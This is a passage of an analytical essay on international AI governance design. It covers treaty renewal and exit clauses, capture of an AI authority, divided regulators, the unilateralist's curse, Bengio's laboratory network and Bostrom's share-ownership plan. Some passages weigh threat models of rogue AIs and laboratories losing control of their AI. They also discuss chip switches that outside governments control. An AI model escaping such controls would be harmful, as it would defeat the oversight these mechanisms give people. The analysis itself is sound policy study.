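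Now A does better by waiting in both cases. With these numbers, waiting stays better as long as the chance of a lapse is below 10%.

Renewal could also be staggered, so that the limits on training, data centres and chip production come up for renewal in different years. If the training limit lapsed while the limit on data centres had 18 months left, a government would have to break the data-centre limit to be ready to train on the first day, and inspectors would have a good chance of noticing. If this reduced the benefit of a lead to 0.5 and the harm from a lag to 0.8, preparing early at a cost of 1 would no longer be worthwhile. This protection lasts only while members keep renewing the other limits, because nothing stops them from preparing for the end of the last one.

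The fallback rule also has a drawback, since a pause that continues unless most members end it is close to permanent. As a compromise, the limit could rise gradually if members could not agree, perhaps by a factor of three each year. That would avoid both a sudden race and a ban that nobody could end, although a patient government that wanted a higher limit could still get it by blocking every agreement.

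### The exit dilemma

A right to withdraw protects members from an authority that has gone wrong, but it also lets a country benefit from a treaty and then leave to build what the treaty forbids.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In March 1993 it gave the required three months' notice that it was leaving, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced again that it was leaving, blaming American hostility and an IAEA resolution, and argued that only one day of notice remained. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006 and kept its bombs despite the Security Council sanctions that followed.

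Finke notes that many members have never recognised North Korea's withdrawal. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2011), a summary of the treaty's terms, counts 188 parties, excluding North Korea. The legal dispute has made little practical difference, because North Korea kept the reactor and spent fuel from its years as a member.

Iran could also withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that members of Iran's parliament were debating an exit in November. If Iran gave notice, its legal duty to admit inspectors would end three months later, because its inspection agreement lasts only as long as its membership of the treaty. Iran can therefore use the threat of leaving as a bargaining tool.

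Leaving out the exit clause creates a different problem. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a member of such a treaty can generally leave only if all the others consent, the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. MacAskill's draft has no exit clause, so if the United States took over the project's data centres, the Netherlands might need American consent to leave lawfully. In practice, it could probably stop supplying chipmaking machines anyway.

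Finke recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances, on four months' notice. His example is a country outside the agreement suddenly obtaining enough chips to catch up. The fastest-built frontier data centre took about four months, so a signatory could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, he would leave out the right to withdraw. That would stop members from defecting, but it would also leave them no lawful way out if somebody captured the authority.

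Scher and colleagues' draft ban on superintelligence has stricter exit rules. It has no end date, and a country may leave only if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, wording common in arms control treaties. The country must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, help the other members certify that it will be unable to train or use dangerous AI after it leaves.

The departing country would have to hand over or destroy every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would also lose its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it would remain subject to Protective Actions, the sabotage and military strikes that the treaty allows against anyone developing superintelligence.

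This is hardly a right to leave in the usual sense. A former member would no longer owe the coalition money or cooperation, but it would not regain the freedom it had before joining. It would also be worse off than members, which can keep using chips under supervision.

Scher and colleagues want to restrict withdrawal because a country that left to build superintelligence might lead others to follow, and the superintelligence would endanger everyone, whether or not its builder belonged to the treaty. They say the conditions go beyond any they readily found in earlier treaties. If they are right about the danger, letting a country escape the ban by giving notice would make little sense. But because ending the ban takes the consent of both the United States and China, either could keep it in force even if the danger turns out not to be real or researchers make superintelligence safe. A review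 conference would meet every three years, but it could not lift the ban by itself.

The exit conditions would also bind weak countries more than strong ones. The United States and China could probably force Japan to give up its chips, but nobody could easily force the United States to do so. The paper mentions possible remedies, such as switches that would let the two powers permanently disable each other's chips, or moving important data centres to other countries. The draft leaves these out to keep the number of deterrents as low as possible.

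### Expiry when somebody has already captured the authority

An expiry date should help against capture, because whoever has captured the body must win a vote to stay in control, and opponents do not have to organise a majority to remove them. This works only if the captor does not control the voters.

The 1933 law that let Hitler's government legislate without parliament had a four-year limit. By 1937 the Nazis held every seat in parliament, which renewed the law that January and again in 1939. Hitler extended it by decree in 1943. The expiry date made no difference because the members of parliament who could have let the law lapse were no longer independent.

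How long a captor lasts therefore depends heavily on his chance of losing each renewal vote. Suppose votes take place every ten years and he has a 50% chance of losing each one. If he takes over halfway between two votes, he will remain for an average of 15 years. If his chance of losing is 10%, the average rises to 95 years, and if he controls the vote completely, he will never have to leave. With the same 10% chance, voting every two years would cut the average from 95 years to 19.

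Frequent votes can also end an authority that is still needed. If each vote has a 4% chance of failing because of an unrelated quarrel, the chance that the authority ends by accident within twenty years is 8% with a vote every ten years and 34% with a vote every two. In February 1999, for example, China vetoed the renewal of a UN peacekeeping force in Macedonia, a few weeks after Macedonia had recognised Taiwan. China said the force had done its job.

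The safest voters on renewal would be people the authority cannot appoint, pay or threaten. National parliaments might be suitable, if the treaty required, say, six of nine to approve each renewal. Anyone who had captured the authority would then have to win over several parliaments separately. But the parliaments would rely on inspectors and auditors for information, so these would also have to be independent of the authority.

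A vote against renewal would not stop someone who had captured the institution and could ignore the result. An inspectorate would lose its access to sites and its funding when its mandate expired, but a project with superintelligence might need neither permission nor money to continue. Chips that need regular permission from outside governments to keep running could enforce the expiry date, unless the person in control already had an unencrypted copy of the AI.

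Withdrawal could make capture worse under the draft ban on superintelligence. If one faction controlled both governments on the Executive Council, a country that wanted to leave would have to destroy its chips or transfer them to control that the Council approved. Either choice would leave the country weaker against the faction it was trying to escape. A safer rule would let it place the chips in a neutral country, with several governments holding the keys.

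Separating the limits on AI from the authority's own powers would also help. If they expire together, members have to choose between renewing an authority they distrust and starting a race. National laws could instead keep the limit on training runs in force after the authority had lost its power to switch off chips or grant exemptions. Inspectors would still have to check compliance, so their mandate would need a separate expiry date and a different group of governments to renew it.

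## Several bodies instead of one

Founders who want different governments to renew different powers could also give those powers to different bodies, so that nobody could capture them all at once. Writers on AI use words like "pluralism" and "decentralisation" for at least three such arrangements.

| Arrangement | Example | What a captor of one body gains | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
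| Divided functions | One body inspects and another punishes | Control of one job | Problems that belong to no body's mandate |
| Joint consent | Five regulators must all approve a project | The ability to block, but not to approve | Good projects fail too |
| Several developers | Laboratories in five countries build AI | One of five comparable AI systems | More places for an accident, and perhaps a race |

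### Separate bodies for separate jobs

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that AI will end up with a *regime complex*, a collection of overlapping international arrangements in which no institution has authority over the others. Climate policy already works this way. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses the science, governments negotiate under a separate treaty, and bodies such as the Green Climate Fund pay for projects. For AI, the paper predicts separate arrangements for scientific assessment, standards, security, and sharing the benefits.

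One reason to have several bodies is that their jobs need different methods and members. The IPCC takes six or seven years over each round of assessments, and an AI report on that schedule would be out of date long before it appeared. China might join a scientific panel but would be very unlikely to join a group that restricts chip exports to China. Governments can also start with codes of conduct instead of waiting years for a treaty.

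Dividing the functions among several bodies limits what someone gains by capturing one of them. Someone who controlled the scientific panel could slant its reports, but could not search a data centre or punish anyone. However, this protection fails if the other bodies trust the captured one. If enforcers act on whatever the inspectors report, whoever controls the inspectors also decides who gets punished.

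Brazil and Argentina have a partial remedy. Since 1991 they have had a joint nuclear agency that sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants. The IAEA inspects the same plants and must reach its own conclusions, so a false report from one agency would probably conflict with the other's.

Division also makes it harder to act. Suppose that stopping a dangerous AI project takes four steps: scientists recognise the danger, a standards body forbids the work, inspectors find it, and enforcers stop it. If each body has a 90% chance of doing its part in time, the chance that all four do is

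0.9⁴ ≈ 66%.

A single authority would have to take the same steps, but its director could order a slow department to hurry, which nobody in a regime complex can do.

### Centralised or fragmented?

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked at how older international bodies had dealt with the choice between one body and several. One of their examples is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. It encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and no climate body could overrule it. Governments did not agree to phase down the substitutes until 2016. The problem arose because ozone and climate belonged to different treaties, not because anyone had captured the institutions. Something similar could happen if a development bank paid for large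 data centres in countries that AI inspectors had no right to enter.

A central body can prevent such conflicts, sometimes without giving orders. Cihon and colleagues describe how negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade restrictions for fear of breaking World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. This is evidence that central bodies are effective, but it is also a little worrying, because the WTO was shaping policy well outside its own subject.

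Central bodies are slow to set up when many countries take part. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. A small group of countries could act sooner on AI, though its rules would not bind anyone outside it.

It is unclear whether dividing authority among several bodies makes capture less likely. A single body gives lobbyists one place to concentrate their efforts. But if there are twenty bodies, a rich government or company can send experts to every meeting, while a poor country may have to choose two or three. Cihon and colleagues conclude that the details matter more than the number of institutions, and that being stuck with a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They advised governments to watch whether the separate bodies filled the gaps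 by themselves. Six years later there are many more places to discuss AI, but the most important gap remains, because no international body has the right to inspect a frontier laboratory.

Fragmentation also allows *forum shopping*, in which a government takes an issue to whichever body is likely to give the answer it wants. When developing countries raised intellectual property at the UN's trade and development body, richer countries moved the subject to a specialised agency and then to the WTO, over the developing countries' protests. Weaker parties can use the same tactic. Campaigners frustrated with the UN's disarmament talks helped get a ban on landmines negotiated elsewhere in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined it, and a ban on superintelligence without the United States and China would not achieve much.

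### Five regulators and one dangerous project

For an AI company, forum shopping means looking for the most lenient regulator. Suppose five bodies each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous project, and that their mistakes are independent. If the company needs only one approval, the chance that it gets one is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

If all five must approve, the chance is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. But regulators also make mistakes about good projects. If each approves a good project 90% of the time, all five do so only

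0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

of the time. The thresholds in between are often better than either extreme.

| Approvals needed | Dangerous project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 99.999% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 99.95% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59% |

If companies propose as many dangerous projects as good ones, requiring five approvals instead of four is worthwhile only if the harm from a dangerous project is more than 729 times the benefit of a good one. That could easily be true of an attempt to build superintelligence but is unlikely for a system that reads X-rays.

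A national regulator can refuse a product in its own territory, as China did when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. That power would not work against an AI system that could do harm everywhere once somebody had trained it anywhere. Five national regulators would therefore not give the world joint consent over such a system, and they belong in the first row of the table.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study this problem in a general form. Several people can each take some action that would affect everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, but they estimate the benefits separately and make random errors. If anyone can act alone, the person with the most optimistic estimate decides. When the action is in fact harmful, and each of N people has a probability p of thinking it beneficial, the chance that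 somebody goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

In one of their examples, the action's true value is −1 and the errors in people's estimates of it have a standard deviation of 1. A single person would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time, but with five people the chance that at least one does is about 58%. Nobody has to be selfish or biased for this to happen. Many people could have released rabbits in Australia in 1859, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought a few rabbits could do little harm.

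The curse also works in reverse. When any one party can block an action, the most pessimistic one decides, and too little happens. In 2018 the American chipmaker Qualcomm needed nine competition authorities to approve its $44 billion purchase of NXP, a Dutch company. Eight did, but China, which was in a trade dispute with the United States, let the deadline pass, and Qualcomm gave up. Joint consent would give every participating government the same opportunity to use an AI project as leverage in other disputes.

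Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position hold a majority vote and follow the result even if they disagree with it. If they cannot communicate, each can demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one version of their model, four people who know about the unilateralist's curse should each act only if the estimated benefit is at least one standard deviation above zero. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, stresses that the curse does not affect all collective action, because people who know they are fallible can allow for it. That is correct, but a laboratory in a race has a strong incentive to believe its own optimistic estimate.

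Who gets a vote also matters. If only those able to take the action can vote, the vote excludes everyone who thought it a bad idea and never acquired the ability. For example, a vote among countries with frontier AI would exclude every country that had decided not to build it, so the result would probably favour going ahead.

Another reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends people who act without permission. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much historical progress came from dissidents. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War in 1971, although most people with access would presumably have voted against it. An AI authority should want its engineers to behave like Ellsberg if they discover a cover-up. A mistaken warning usually wastes some time and causes some embarrassment, whereas a mistaken decision to build superintelligence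 might be impossible to correct. So it makes sense to let anyone raise an alarm but to require several approvals for a dangerous training run.

### A network of laboratories

Developing AI, as well as regulating it, can be divided among several bodies. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio proposed that several democracies set up independent non-profit laboratories to develop AI that could defend people against *rogue AIs*. These are systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them to.

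Governments would provide most of the money but would not run the laboratories. An umbrella organisation would set common safety rules and might pool computers. The rules would forbid using the AI for military or economic dominance. The laboratories would share their discoveries with one another but keep many of them secret from outsiders.

Bengio's main reason for having several laboratories is to avoid a single point of failure. If one of the democracies became a dictatorship, or one laboratory lost control of its AI, the others could respond with systems of about the same ability. This is an advantage over Forethought's proposed joint AGI project, where anyone who seized the project would face no rival with comparable AI. The advantage depends on the laboratories sharing their results, because one that hid a breakthrough could pull ahead.

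If five laboratories share what they know and each has a 10% chance of letting a thief in, there is again a 41% chance that at least one does, and the thief gets what all five know. The umbrella organisation is another weakness, because whoever allocates the computers can withhold them from a laboratory that disobeys. Bengio recognised that government money might come with conditions, and wanted the democracies to negotiate the funding together so that none could use a laboratory for its own ends. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), he still counts the concentration of power among the strong as one of three new kinds of catastrophic risk, alongside chaos caused by weak actors and the loss of control to rogue AIs.

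A laboratory's own caution does not restrain its rivals. *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* models a developer whose funders care about safety more than profit, and assumes that safe AGI is possible. Even under these assumptions, the developer cannot minimise the harm from unrestricted products that profit-seeking companies release, because it can only compete with those products after they exist. Bengio's network would therefore also need binding rules for outsiders, and he called for regulation alongside it.

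### Bridge powers and Macron's proposal

In 2026, governments without frontier AI gained a more immediate reason to want their own. On 2 June, Anthropic gave European organisations access to Claude Mythos 5, a model that could help them find flaws in critical software. Ten days later, the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, and lifted the order on 1 July. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, August 2026) uses this episode to argue that mid-sized economies, which it calls *bridge powers*, should build frontier models together.

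A few countries would start by pooling chips, electricity, researchers and data, and others could join later. Sweden, for example, could offer low-carbon power. New techniques for *distributed training* let data centres in different countries work on the same model, so the countries would not need one enormous site. The partners would have guaranteed access to the model and a say in how engineers trained and tested it.

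The obstacles are large, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey admit most of them. Europe has about a tenth of the working AI computing power of the United States. Distributed training lets countries combine their chips but does not give them more, and nobody has demonstrated the newest methods at the scale of the largest models. According to Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which describes an earlier memo on the plan, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count is less encouraging than it sounds because it includes people who were born elsewhere and now work for American companies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is more cautious and argues that middle powers cannot match the United States or China at every level from chips to applications and should not try to become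 self-sufficient.

President Emmanuel Macron of France took up a similar idea at the UN on 22 September 2026. In *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*, the Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports that Macron said nobody wanted to be a vassal of the great powers, and that he proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build frontier open-source models. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) adds that he wanted every region to be able to audit the models it uses. He also acknowledged that a race to build frontier AI was under way and said France intended to take part.

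The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published in November, describes a shared interest in advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". Making AI widely available can conflict with making it safe. Once developers release an open model, no government can cut anyone off from it, so such a model would have solved Europe's problem in June. But governments also cannot recall the model if it turns out to help people make biological weapons. Bengio's laboratories would keep their most dangerous work secret for that reason.

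The bridge powers would reduce American and Chinese dominance but would add a competitor. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey say only that a partnership could choose to put safety first, and that it would not do so automatically. Macron's auditing proposal is easier to support because a country that can examine foreign models gains some independence without building anything dangerous itself. Auditing also needs far less computing power.

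### Owning shares in AGI

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes spreading ownership of AI companies instead of creating a new authority. One or more companies would build AGI under the laws of a host country, probably the United States, and people, pension funds and governments worldwide could buy shares. Even rival governments could invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Bostrom thinks a Chinese official who owned part of an American AI company would have less reason to sabotage it. The plan could also start quickly, because stock markets and company law already exist.

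Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than a national project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. A project that belonged equally to all Americans would exclude 95.8% of humanity and have a coefficient of about 0.96. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership.

This comparison may be reasonable for profits but is misleading for control. Imagine a company in which one person has 51% of the votes and everyone else on Earth has an equal share of the other 49%. Its Gini coefficient is 0.51, much lower than either of Bostrom's figures, but that person can win every vote.

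Bostrom's own example separates profits from votes. Class A shares carry one vote, class B shares 10 and class C shares 1,000. Say the company issues 900 class A shares, 90 class B and 10 class C. The total is

900 × 1 + 90 × 10 + 10 × 1,000 = 11,800 votes.

Class C shareholders would own 1% of the company and have 85% of the votes, while class A shareholders would own 90% and have less than 8% of the votes. Bostrom says his numbers are only an illustration and that votes should ideally be widely spread too, but a company's founders would have a strong reason to keep the class C shares.

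In Forethought's note on world government, MacAskill and Hadshar argue that if a company became the de facto world government, its largest shareholders would rule, and they probably represent a small part of society. The chief executive might also start ignoring them once he had AGI. Shareholders can normally sue or sell their shares, but neither would help much against a company that no court could control. People without shares would not have even those options.

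Bostrom replies to the point about representation that savers delegate their votes to fund managers much as citizens delegate theirs to politicians. The fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in large American companies. But people usually choose a fund for its fees and returns, and have little idea how it would vote on the goals of a superintelligence.

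The host government would still have the most power, because it could nationalise the company. As checks, Bostrom suggests legal promises, data centres abroad and switches that several countries control through split keys. *Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025) reports that critics doubt whether even the United States could make such promises credible. Bostrom answered that investors still buy American bonds. But a government has much less to gain by defaulting on a bond than by seizing a company that could give it control of the world.

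Open Global Investment is therefore more convincing as a way to share profits and calm rivals than as a check on power. Bostrom intends it mainly for the years before superintelligence, and compares it with other imperfect plans that governments might accept. The plan also does not guarantee several developers. In one version, the host government helps a single company buy or hold back its competitors, so there would be only one AGI project, even if it had millions of shareholders.

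### Five bodies with one paymaster

Five regulators funded by one government have the same weakness as auditors who all answer to one leader. If there is a 5% chance that the government pressures them all into approving a dangerous project, the chance that all five approve it is about 5% instead of 0.001%.

One government can also weaken many bodies at once. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. A regime complex for AI that relied on American money could lose its scientists, inspectors and standards experts at the same time. To be independent, the bodies would need separate funders and staff, and preferably separate sources of information. That would be expensive, because they would be competing for the same few qualified people.

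### When diversity is worth its cost in safety

Having several inspectorates is usually worth the money. If each has a 60% chance of detecting a violation and they work independently, the chance that at least one of five detects it is

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%.

They would also raise more false alarms, but these do little harm if an alarm leads only to a closer look.

Having several developers makes an accident more likely, but the others may be able to contain the damage. Suppose each laboratory independently has a 2% chance per year of losing control of its AI. With five laboratories, the chance that at least one does is about 9.6%. If the others could always contain the damage, five would be safer than one. If they could never contain it, five would be almost five times as dangerous. The risks are equal if the others contain about 79% of accidents, assuming that nobody could contain an accident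 at a lone laboratory.

If the other laboratories contain an accident only half the time, five laboratories carry a 4.8% risk of an uncontained accident, 2.8 points more than one laboratory. Someone who thinks tyranny and loss of control are equally bad should accept that added risk only if having rivals cuts the yearly chance of tyranny by more than 2.8 points. That is impossible if a lone project has a 1% chance of producing a tyranny, but quite plausible if it has a 10% chance. A race would weaken the case for several developers, because each laboratory would have less time for safety.

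Governments have split control of the smallpox virus between two countries. In 1978, after the disease had disappeared from nature, the virus escaped from a university laboratory in Birmingham and killed a medical photographer. Other laboratories then destroyed or gave up their samples, and since the 1980s only two, one in the United States and one in Russia, have officially held the live virus. The World Health Organization inspects both and reviews their research. With two holders, neither country has to trust the other with the only stock, and there are few places from which the virus could leak. Two or three AI developers under several independent inspectorates might be a similar compromise, although it would be harder to maintain, because one developer might dominate the others by working faster, which neither smallpox laboratory can do.
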